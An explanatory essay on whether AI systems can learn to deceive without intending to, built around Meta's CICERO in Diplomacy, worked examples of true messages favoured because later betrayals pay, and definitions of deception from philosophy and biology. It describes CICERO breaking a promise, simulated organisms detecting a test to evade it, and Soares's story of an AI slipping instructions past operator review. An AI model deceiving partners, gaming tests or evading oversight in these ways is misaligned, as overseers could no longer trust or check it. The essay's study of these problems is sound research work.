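# Whether AI Systems Can Learn to Deceive Without Any Intent to Deceive

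## Diplomacy, CICERO and the player who means what it says and then attacks

An AI system might learn to mislead people because doing so improved its results in training, even though nobody built any part of it to deceive and no step in its calculations aims to create a false belief. This would be deception without intent, and ordinary speech has no good word for it. A liar knows the truth and says something else, but such a system might say only things that match its plans at the time and still leave the people who rely on it worse off, to its own advantage.

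The board game Diplomacy suits the study of this idea because promises matter in it and players can gain by breaking them. In November 2022 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy by negotiating with people in everyday English. Meta published CICERO's design and code and released transcripts of its games, so outsiders can compare what it told people with what it then did. This makes CICERO useful to study even though it is old by now and language models negotiate with one another over the same map in Softmax's online league, *Cogplomacy*.

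### Promises that nobody has to keep

Diplomacy is a game for seven players, who play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe in 1901. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, the map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Players command armies and fleets, with no more than one unit in a region. Each turn, a unit gets one order: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water.

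Diplomacy has no dice, and all units are equally strong, so one army attacking another produces a standoff. An attack with two units against one succeeds. The second unit may belong to another player, and it often has to, because a country can rarely advance against its neighbours on its own.

Before submitting orders, players talk privately in pairs about whatever they like. Most messages, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), are about past and future moves, alliances, or news about third parties (“Did Turkey talk to you?”). All seven players then submit orders that take effect simultaneously, and no rule requires players to do what they said they would.

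If England and France agree to leave each other alone, France can send its armies east against Germany, which would be too risky with a hostile England behind it. This also leaves the port of Brest empty, one move away from any English fleet in the Channel. Because orders take effect simultaneously, France will learn that England has broken the agreement only when the fleet has landed. Players call such a betrayal a stab. Sending the armies away is how France benefits from trusting England, and it is also what gives England something to gain by attacking.

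A player who stabs an ally takes a risk, because the victim may spend the rest of the game making sure that the traitor loses, and the other players will have noticed. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the program, quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that top players “pick their moments to be ruthless”. The size of the risk depends on the format. In the league where CICERO played, nobody could see anyone else's username during a game, so a bad reputation was hard to carry from one game to the next. Play stopped at the end of the game year 1908 whether or not anyone had won. If nobody had, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres, so someone who finished with ten centres scored four times as much as someone with five. Near the end of such a game, a victim has little time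 left to retaliate, and a large power gains more from one extra centre than a small power does.

### How a program learns what pays

CICERO learned part of its play by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Nobody tells it which moves were good, so it has to learn this from how games end. To do so, it uses value estimates, which are learned numbers that estimate how well the game will end from a given situation.

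Take a toy game in which a program has one army and can send it either to the hills or to the valley. Neither place earns anything by itself. The program gets 1 if it goes on to win and 0 if it loses. It starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both places, and after each game it moves the estimate for the place it chose a tenth of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

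A win from the hills raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.55, and a loss in the next game lowers it to 0.495. Each game changes the estimate only slightly, but if the hills lead to victory seven times in ten and the valley four times in ten, the two estimates will hover around 0.7 and 0.4 over thousands of games. These numbers don't show why the hills win more often. The hills could be easy to defend or lie next to a careless neighbour, and the estimate would be the same.

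The thousands of games usually come from self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in games with two players and strictly opposed interests, such as chess or Go, certain self-play methods will eventually produce a player that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee does not hold for games that need cooperation, because copies of one program can settle on conventions that other players don't understand. In earlier experiments on negotiation, self-play produced high scores and language that no human could interpret, and an algorithm with superhuman results in two-player Diplomacy did badly in games with several people. Meta's team therefore penalised CICERO during self-play for straying too far from the way humans play.

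Value estimates become more useful once a program also plans. A Stanford lecture on strategic games describes earlier bots that trained for as long as two months on thousands of processors and then answered almost instantly, as if from a lookup table, while their human opponents took time to think about hard decisions. A planner does some computation during the game. It predicts what the other players will do, averages the value estimates of the situations each possible action might lead to, and picks the action with the best average.

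In the toy game, suppose the army can reach the hills, worth 0.7, only if a neighbour stays out of them. Otherwise it remains at home, which is worth 0.3. The program estimates a 60% chance that the neighbour will stay out, so heading for the hills is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, more than the valley's certain 0.4. The neighbour then sends a message that lowers the program's estimate to 20%. Heading for the hills is now worth only 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the program chooses the valley. If it had told a third player “I'm going to the hills” between the two calculations, it would have truthfully stated its plan and then gone to the valley.

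### An honest winner

CICERO combines a planner with a language model, which turns the moves the planner currently favours into messages. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where players had five minutes to negotiate before each turn. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, it played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told CICERO's opponents that they were playing against a program.

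CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven players share the total score in each game, so an even split would give each about 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, came second among the 19 who had played five or more, and won an eight-game tournament within the league. No player wrote anything during the games that suggested they had recognised it as a machine, although one voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat afterwards.

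The format probably helped CICERO. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary by an experienced Diplomacy player, points out that five minutes is plenty of time for a computer but very little for a person keeping up six conversations, and that people who cannot tell which player is the bot cannot exploit its habits. The commentator would not have expected the same program to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. For the question of deception, the format matters less than what CICERO's makers said about how it had won.

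Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had reached human-level play with CICERO, an agent that was “largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners”. Meta AI promoted this honesty on its website with a video headed “Using honesty as a tactic”. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* reproduces a comment by Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, describing CICERO as “ruthless” as well as resilient and patient.

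Mike Lewis, another member of the team, suggested in a tweet how CICERO could be both honest and ruthless. It was “designed to never intentionally backstab”, he wrote in the tweet, which is quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, but “sometimes it changes its mind...”. This claim covers only the moment when CICERO sends a message, when what it says about its moves should match the moves it is planning. The planner runs again every time a message comes in or goes out, and when the turn ends CICERO plays the latest plan. An ally who took an earlier message as a commitment has therefore misunderstood it.

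### Galicia

On the day CICERO was announced, Zijlstra (2022) published *Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI*, a recording of a full game he played against six copies of CICERO, with every message visible. Zijlstra is an expert player who also co-wrote the *Science* paper. A little over 26 minutes in, Austria, one of the bots, tells Russia that it will keep Galicia a DMZ, a demilitarised zone that neither side is to enter. Galicia is not a supply centre, but it borders Vienna and Budapest, which are Austrian home centres, and Warsaw, which is a Russian one, so an army from either country there threatens the other. Less than a minute later on the recording, Austria moves an army into Galicia.

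This episode is poor evidence that CICERO is treacherous by habit, because both sides broke their word over the same region. *On the Diplomacy AI* follows what appears to be the same game, and in that account the human, playing Russia, violates an agreement with Austria over Galicia. Austria had not answered him that turn, and he took the silence as a sign that it was about to attack. This would have been a reasonable fear with human opponents, since people do tend to go quiet with those they are about to attack. Against a bot it was a mistake, and it probably led to the war with Austria that almost eliminated him. The episode does still show a system whose makers called it honest giving a plain promise and making a contrary move in close succession.

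Several things could have produced that gap. The planner may have recalculated after the message was sent and found a better move, as in the toy game. The language model may have written a message that never matched the plan, which Bakhtin and colleagues admit happened occasionally. Or the attack may have been the plan all along, which the design was supposed to prevent. Russia cannot tell which of these happened because it sees only the message and the attack.

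The difference between deceiving someone and changing a plan matters a great deal in human dealings. *We need to talk about Cicero* illustrates it with two people who plan to share a flat. If one has already signed for another place and lets the other go on believing in the arrangement to avoid an awkward talk, that is deception. If both sign a lease intending to live together, and a week later one gets a dream job in a different town and pulls out, that is a change of plan. The essay adds that even an honest change of plan brings duties, above all to tell the other person quickly, and that a flatmate who takes the job and keeps quiet for weeks has done something worse than one who calls the same day. It finds that CICERO did not act as if it recognised such duties, and that a change of mind probably cannot explain all of the promises it broke. That dispute depends on the details of other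 games.

On Lewis's defence, CICERO is like the flatmate who got the job. Even if that is right, and every message it sent was true to its plan at the time, we still need to explain why it sent that message and not another. A player in a negotiation can almost always choose between several true statements, or say nothing. A person with a long record of sincere promises and convenient changes of heart might have drifted, without ever planning a lie, towards promises that leave a profitable way out. When a program learns from results, some of its good results will have come from breaking agreements. Can those gains influence which messages it sends, and if so, what should we call that?

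## How gains from a later betrayal can raise the value of a true statement

In a November 2022 comment on LessWrong, an online forum, the essayist Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, argued that gains from a later betrayal can shape the messages a program sends. He was commenting on a post about Meta's paper on CICERO, and he accepted for the sake of argument the makers' claim that CICERO is honest in every exchange. Even then, he wrote, CICERO will betray an ally who trusts it and moves into a position where betrayal would benefit it.

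Branwen assumes that CICERO is trained end to end, so that the results of games adjust the whole system together (this would need to be checked against its published design). Some statements lead, several turns later, to a profitable betrayal. If those later gains feed into the value estimates, the program will learn to favour the statements that preceded them. Branwen calls this "smuggling in manipulation & deception", because the program has no deception module and nothing in its planning aims to deceive. Nobody can say why it chose option A over an equally honest option B, but option A later "unexpectedly" produces an opening, and the program takes it.

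Branwen was not sure that this happens in CICERO. Its planning algorithm, piKL, is complicated, and Branwen thought causal influence diagrams might help. In these diagrams, arrows run from an agent's choices to the things they affect and on to its rewards. Branwen also left open what to call the behaviour if it is real. CICERO might be merely opportunistic, or it might resemble a person who sincerely promises not to steal something, is more convincing because the promise is sincere, and later gives in to temptation.

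Branwen concludes that honesty, like security or reliability, is a property of a whole system, and that "the composition of many 'honest' components can yield deceptive actions". An inspector could confirm that the messages from a program's language model match its current plan, and that its planner picks the best plan it can find, but still not know whether an ally can safely leave a border unguarded.

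### Two true sentences

Suppose a program playing Germany has a non-aggression pact with France. This turn it plans to send its fleet to Denmark and an army to the Ruhr, next to the French border. It can send France one message before the turn ends. Message A is "My fleet is going to Denmark", and message B is "My army is going to the Ruhr". Both are true. After A, France assumes Germany is busy in the north and leaves the border open with probability 0.7. After B, the probability that France leaves it open is 0.3.

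On the following turn Germany can keep the agreement or attack. The numbers below are the shares of the final score it can expect.

| | Keep the agreement | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Border open | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Border guarded | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Germany will therefore attack if the border is open and keep the peace if it is not, which gives the two messages different values:

A: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.44

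B: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.36

For a player who always kept faith, both messages would be worth 0.30. Everything above that comes from attacking France.

The program can learn these values itself, using the update rule from the toy game. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.30 for both messages. If it sends A, France leaves the border open, and Germany attacks and finishes with half the score, the estimate for A rises to 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.32. Message B gets the same increase whenever France leaves the border open after it, but that happens less than half as often. If the program keeps trying both messages, the estimates will average about 0.39 for A and 0.34 for B after ten games with each, and in the long run they will hover around 0.44 and 0.36. As with the hills, the estimates don't show why A does better, because the attack comes a turn after the message and the update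 uses only the final score.

The gap between the messages is a product of two differences:

value of A − value of B = (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.08

The first bracket is the effect of the wording on France, and the second is what Germany gains by attacking across an open border. If either is zero, Germany has no reason to prefer A. If the designers subtract a penalty of 0.10 from Germany's score whenever it breaks the agreement, attacking across an open border is worth 0.40 and the gap shrinks to 0.04. With any penalty above 0.20, attacking is worth less than the 0.30 Germany gets by keeping the peace. Germany then keeps the agreement whatever France does, so both messages are worth 0.30 and it no longer prefers A. A penalty for false statements would change nothing, since Germany hasn't made any.

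### What has to be true of the speaker

The example depends on three conditions:

1. The value estimates count what the speaker gains from its own later betrayals.
2. The speaker's choice of words depends on those estimates.
3. Nothing binds its later moves to its earlier words.

Most reinforcement learning meets the first condition by default. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) drew causal influence diagrams for this kind of training and proved that such an agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Their analysis covers reinforcement learning in general, not CICERO specifically. In their sense, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting it directly. For example, Germany would gain if it could simply declare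 the French border open next turn.

The same theorem shows how to remove that incentive. If training rewards each action only for its immediate result, the agent has no incentive to control anything beyond the present step. Sending a message earns Germany no immediate reward, so this training would not favor A over B. A program trained this way would also play Diplomacy poorly, because it would not plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add foresight through an overseer, who rates how useful each action looks for the future without seeing how it turned out. They acknowledge that the agent might then learn to manipulate the overseer, and that it might miss good strategies that no overseer understands.

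The second condition fails if Germany picks its messages by tossing a coin. It would then send A half the time, find the border open in half its games and attack in all of those. Its average score would be 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a faithful player. So a program can betray often and profit from it even when those gains don't affect which messages it sends. If Germany instead chooses messages by their value, it always sends A and attacks in 70% of its games.

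A system's messages can also depend on its value estimates indirectly, even if it never scores or compares messages. Suppose Germany is played by a planner that chooses moves and a language model that truthfully announces them. If the planner's value estimates account for how France will react to the announcement, the planner may choose a move partly because the truth about it will sound reassuring.

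On the third condition, the penalty in the example binds Germany's moves to its words because a breach would leave Germany worse off than keeping its word. A rule that forbade the attack would also bind them. Retaliation partly binds them by lowering the 0.50, but this effect weakens as the game nears its end.

### Selection without foresight

Branwen adds in an aside that evolution could produce the same effect, as could any method that scores whole systems by their results without looking inside them. Suppose a thousand programs playing Germany all attack when they find the border open, but half always send A and half always send B. Those that send A will average 0.44 and those that send B 0.36. If we repeatedly replace low scorers with copies of high scorers, sending A will spread. The first two conditions hold for this selection process even though the programs themselves compute no values.

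*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (Jose, 2023) describes a case of this kind that arose by accident in biology. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from replicating faster. He made the simulation pause after every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms soon evolved to recognise the test environment, stop replicating there and start again once released. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began speeding up at random, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by deleting fast replicators in the ordinary environment as they appeared. The organisms could not think, so a search for deceptive thoughts would have found nothing. Like the penalty for betrayal in the German example, Ofria's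 remedy penalised the unwanted result itself.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, deliberately produced a related effect. They distinguish an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would raise the score, from one that a given learner would learn to follow. In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it only on the present round's reward, so it should have learned to defect, and ordinary learners did. Then they added an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated with their future selves, although no individual learner's training gave any weight to the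 future.

Q-learning, a simple algorithm, showed the same effect without an outer loop. Again with no weight on future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its previous and current moves were usually the same, so it attributed rewards to its current cooperation that actually came from cooperating a round earlier. Krueger and colleagues could largely suppress the effect by rotating the learners through different copies of the game, so that none received the later rewards of its own cooperation. The same method did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. These tests involve no deception, but they show that setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not necessarily stop later payoffs from influencing what a system learns.

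### Four ways to arrive at the same attack

France knows only that Germany said its fleet was going to Denmark, that the fleet went there, and that Germany attacked a turn later. At least four different histories fit these facts.

Germany may have been opportunistic, meaning that it told the truth about its plan at the time and later broke the agreement because it gained by doing so, but had not chosen its words to create that opportunity. The Germany that tosses a coin is opportunistic in this sense. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that CICERO can omit information as well as change its mind. Omissions are harder to classify. Germany did not mention its army in the Ruhr when it sent message A, and whether that was opportunistic depends on why it left the army out.

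If Germany chose message A because it scores higher than B, and A scores higher because of the attacks that tend to follow, then the program is selecting statements by payoff, as Branwen's argument describes. An outsider cannot distinguish this from opportunism in a single game, but could do so by retraining the program with a betrayal penalty above 0.20. The attacks would stop in both cases, but an opportunistic Germany would keep sending the same mixture of messages, while one that selected its statements by payoff would lose its preference for A.

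Self-deception requires a belief about one's own future conduct, which neither of these programs has. Suppose Germany also forecasts its own conduct, puts the chance that it will keep the peace next year at 95%, and tells France so, although in its past games it attacked every time it found the border open. The forecast is then wrong, possibly for an ordinary reason such as too little training data. It becomes self-deception if Germany has access to the record of its past attacks but holds the false forecast because doing so is useful, for instance because France relaxes when Germany sounds confident. Something like this may happen in people, the basis for Branwen's comparison.

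The familiar kind of deception is planned. To mislead France, Germany promises peace when it has already decided to attack, or says its fleet is going to Denmark when it has ordered the fleet elsewhere.

### Deep Deceptiveness

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a conclusion close to Branwen's in a different way. His essay "Deep Deceptiveness" (2023) is written for researchers who hope to train AI systems not to deceive. Most of it is a story that he calls fanciful. In the story, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it shuts down any thought that leads toward deceiving.

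The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. The human operators stop to read them, but thinking about how to avoid their review would count as deceptive, so that line of thought keeps breaking off. A monitoring process detects the interruptions and translates the problem into an abstract form, a method that has worked on many other problems. The problem becomes a network of nodes and weights, in which some nodes stand for operators and some weights for how carefully each operator checks. The guards against deception have never had to work on networks like this one. The AI searches by brute force and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests before the big one.

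Each step in this story is useful and innocent on its own, but together they get the instructions past the people meant to check them. Soares concludes that the problem comes mainly from the fact that deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goal, and less from any property of the AI's thoughts. A system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find ways to exploit this one. He sees two solutions. Developers could ensure that deception really wouldn't help the AI, or they could understand the AI well enough to make sure it never combines its thoughts in a way that leads to deception. In the German example, a penalty above 0.20 achieves the first.

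The AI in Soares's story uses general problem-solving to find its way around the operators at the moment of acting, and it has a representation of them, if a disguised one. Germany, in Branwen's argument, only acts on a running average built up over past games. Branwen's argument therefore applies to much simpler systems, and it doesn't need a guard against deception for the system to get around. But it does need repetition. A betrayal that has never happened in training, and resembles nothing that has, can't have raised the value of anything, whereas Soares's AI could find a new way to deceive at the first attempt.

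People who replied to Soares mostly doubted that the AI would be built as he described. One commenter pointed out that it puts all its intelligence into the bacterium and none into being honest, and argued that if it wanted just as strongly to be open with its operators, it would look for ways its plans might mislead them and fix those plans. Another proposed a guard that translates every abstract plan back into ordinary terms and checks whether it amounts to deception. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, thought the story described an AI that failed to understand the consequences of its own actions, and wondered why it would resort to abstract networks before trying something more mundane. Soares answered that the AI could work out what it is doing but doesn't care to report it, and that making it care is the difficult part.

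Jose considers an AI that wants to be honest. An AI that misleads people without thinking about it could often notice if it checked, and a goal of not deceiving anyone would give it a reason to check. This approach is hopeful for systems that can have such a goal, but it doesn't help with one like Germany, which consists of only two numbers.

### Could a good planner miss its own attack?

The main objection to Branwen's argument is that a program this simple couldn't play Diplomacy well. Attacking France is worth 0.50 to Germany only if Germany attacks at the right time and with the right units. On this view, a program that manages this game after game must represent the betrayals it profits from. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion argued that CICERO would be a bad planner if it had not weighed its chances of betrayal at the earliest opportunity, and that good enough tools for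 inspecting it would show it doing so. The same person expected deception to become intentional more often as systems got better at modelling themselves. The reply was that an agent needs only a false forecast of its own behaviour to deceive, and that training can favour such forecasts because they make what it says more convincing.

The objection is too strong as a general claim. A planner can calculate one turn ahead in detail and use a value estimate for everything after that. If the attack would come after that turn, it affects the choice of message only through the estimate, and the planner can work out how to attack later.

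We can't be so sure about large neural networks, because they may learn to look ahead even if nobody builds a planner into them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. In positions where the network had found a single best line, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy, and in some positions its choice of move depended on this information. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences, though this varies greatly between positions.

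The closest parallel to Germany comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the puzzle by trial and error, without an explicit model of how it works. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal state whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent could abandon a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Training only on results can therefore produce a system that represents what it is going to do, and a strong Diplomacy player trained this way might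 well represent its coming attack on France.

Even then, the represented attack may not have determined the message. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in the Leela network, learned priors (roughly, habits acquired in training) can override the result of looking ahead. An inspector who found the attack inside Germany's network would still have to show that removing it changed which message Germany sent. Where the value estimates are accessible, an easier check is to recalculate them with the attack ruled out. If A falls from 0.44 to 0.30 and B from 0.36 to 0.30, betrayal accounted for the whole preference for A. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) makes a related use of CICERO's own value estimates, judging on the potential victim's behalf whether a partner's proposal is too good to be true.

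Suppose the objection is right, and Germany foresees its attack when it sends message A. The message is still true. To prefer it, Germany needs to represent its own next move and the fact that France leaves the border open 70% of the time after hearing A, but not what France believes or that France is wrong. A person in Germany's place could hardly avoid knowing that the plan works only because France has misjudged them, but a program could calculate 0.44 without any notion of a mistaken belief.

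## Whether deception requires an intention to deceive

Whether Germany deceives France by sending message A depends on what deception is, and philosophers, biologists and AI researchers define it differently.

Most definitions of deception require that someone end up mistaken. France is right that Germany's fleet is going to Denmark. It may also conclude that Germany won't attack next turn, but this turns out to be false only if France acts on it by leaving the border open, since Germany keeps the peace when it finds the border guarded. France's mistake is believing that Germany would keep the peace even if the border were open, which is false whether or not France guards it.

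### Lies, palters and wrong timetables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Message A is not a lie under this definition, because it matches Germany's plan. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made in order to mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

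A person playing Germany who sent message A to put France off its guard would be paltering. The traditional definition of deception, which covers palters as well as lies, requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that they know or believe to be false. A program that only compares 0.44 with 0.36 doesn't do this, so by this definition it does not deceive France. Many philosophers would say that it misleads France, because they use "mislead" whether or not anyone intended the false belief.

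Not all philosophers think deception requires intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that people can deceive unintentionally and by omission. On their broadest definition, someone deceives by causing a false belief, letting one continue or keeping another person from learning the truth. Germany then deceives France with either message, since neither corrects France's mistake. But Steffi also deceives Paul if she tells him that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, believes it and is wrong. The definition therefore counts both a program that profits from France's mistake and a speaker who is simply mistaken as deceivers.

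### Fireflies

Requiring intention conflicts with how biologists use the word "deception". Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although fireflies presumably have no intentions about what other fireflies believe.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that biologists require a benefit to the sender in place of an intention to deceive. A definition of deception has to exclude accidents and mistakes. The traditional definition does this by requiring intention, because what people do intentionally is no accident. Requiring a benefit also excludes them. For example, if a firefly's misleading flash brings it food, natural selection will preserve the habit of flashing, so it is no accident that males keep being misled.

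The philosopher Brian Skyrms made this idea precise in his book *Signals* (2010). On his account, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of what is actually the case, or raises the probability of something that isn't. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his measure of how much information a message m carries about a state of the world q:

I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q given m) / P(q))

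If q is the actual state and the result is negative, the message has moved the receiver away from the truth. Skyrms calls this deception when the sender does it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

Suppose France initially assigns a 40% probability to Germany attacking across an open border. Message A lowers this to 15%, and message B raises it to 60%. Germany would in fact attack, so A carries log₂ (0.15 / 0.40), or about −1.4 bits, and B carries about +0.6 bits. Both messages are true, but only B brings France closer to the truth. Germany also benefits from A, because it gets 0.50 if the border is open but would get only 0.30 if France knew the truth and guarded it. By Skyrms's definition, Germany therefore deceives France if it regularly sends A.

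This result depends on France misjudging Germany from the start. If France knew that Germany attacks across every open border whatever it has said, neither message would change how likely France thinks an attack is. Fallis and Lewis generally assume that receivers respond as well as they can to the sender's strategy, although they add that their approach doesn't depend on this. People who played against CICERO could hardly have learned its strategy, because the league hid usernames during games.

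Skyrms's definition may also be too broad. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species in which a third of the females live on land, a third in water and a third in both. A female that lives in both sends a signal that effectively means "I am either terrestrial or amphibious". This true signal raises the probability of the truth from one third to one half. But it raises the probability that she lives only on land by the same amount, so it counts as misleading under Skyrms's definition. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, likewise finds that the definition can classify perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. Message A is a clearer case of deception, because it makes France think the truth is less likely.

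### Errors that pay

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adapted a definition of deception from research on animal signals for AI systems that communicate with people. Under this definition, a system deceives someone when it sends them a signal, which may be a silence, and they respond in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if the signal meant a certain thing, but that thing is not true. Kenton and colleagues leave out intention because it is difficult to attribute to existing systems. They suggest measuring benefit by the system's training objective, for example by its reward.

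Message A meets these conditions whenever France leaves the border open, because doing so benefits Germany and would be appropriate if A meant that Germany had no plans to attack. But message B also meets them in the 30% of games in which France leaves the border open after hearing it. The definition is based on each signal and its result, not on why Germany chose that signal over another.

Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, instead define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. A Germany that always sends A because it scores well fits this definition. Some of their other examples fit less clearly, such as language models that repeat the common misconception that cracking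 your knuckles can give you arthritis.

Critics can object that definitions without intention count honest error as deception. A language model may repeat the story about knuckles only because it is common in the text the model learned from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the cause is different when a model favours a false statement because it misleads people. The paper describes Park and colleagues' definition as useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model made a particular statement.

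Kenton and colleagues require a benefit partly to exclude errors, but this excludes only errors that don't benefit the system. Suppose a fault makes Germany announce the wrong destination for its fleet, and France opens the border as a result. Germany benefits from the false announcement, so it counts as deception under their definition, even if the fault never occurs again.

The best reply is that the benefit must also explain why the system keeps sending the message. Artiga and Paternotte propose such a definition, on which something is deceptive if it misinforms and has the function of misinforming. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. If a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator, it misinforms its group. This is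 an error rather than deception, since the call exists because of the times it was accurate.

This reply separates two versions of Germany that Kenton and colleagues' definition treats alike. A Germany that chooses its messages by tossing a coin gains whenever France leaves the border open, but those gains don't explain why it sent A. A Germany that goes by its stored averages sends A because France's same mistake in earlier games raised A's average. Selecting statements by their payoff is therefore deception in this functional sense, while opportunism isn't. The false announcement about the fleet starts out as an error, but it would become deception if further training preserved the fault because it increased the payoff.

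Counting an error as deception only when the payoff sustains it answers the objection, but it also makes deception harder to detect. Even a record of every game a finished program has played may not show whether past gains shaped its messages.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a scale that Mitchell and Thompson developed for animals in 1986. The lowest level includes the stick insect, whose body deceives predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is higher up. It may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, has a belief about how the opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief changed. The detectors the paper discusses are meant for deception like the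 poker player's. Germany, with its stored averages, is more like the dog, so such a detector might find nothing in it.

### Would Germany still have sent message A?

An agent's intentions are its reasons for acting, and researchers can test for them by changing the circumstances. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

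Ward and three of the same co-authors had already included intention in a formal definition of deception in "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023), which uses causal games (causal influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker). Under this definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the claim although it is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), researchers can apply the definition by observing behaviour, without looking for beliefs inside a program, and it covers deception through true statements or omission. In the 2026 paper's version for algorithms, the target acts as though the claim were true and the algorithm does not.

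For Germany, the claim is that it would keep the peace even with an open border. France acts as though this were true when it sends its armies elsewhere. Germany doesn't, since it attacks. What remains to be settled is whether Germany intentionally caused France's decision. The causal diagram looks like this:

Germany's message → France's belief → France's move → Germany's later payoff

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path between the agent's decision and its payoff. The same condition applies to the incentives that Farquhar and colleagues studied. But an incentive depends on what the best possible agent could gain by controlling the outcome, not on why a particular agent acted, which is what determines intention.

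Suppose France were guaranteed to leave the border open after message B whenever it would have done so after message A. B would then also be worth 0.44, and Germany would have no reason to prefer A. By this test, Germany sent A intending to keep the border open. With a betrayal penalty above 0.20, both messages are worth 0.30 even without the guarantee, so the guarantee makes no difference and Germany has no such intention.

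We can also apply the test one step earlier in the diagram. If France were guaranteed to make the same mistake after B as after A, it would leave the border open just as often, and B would again be worth 0.44. This suggests Germany intended France's mistake too. Ward and colleagues want their definition to include means as well as ends, so that a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans.

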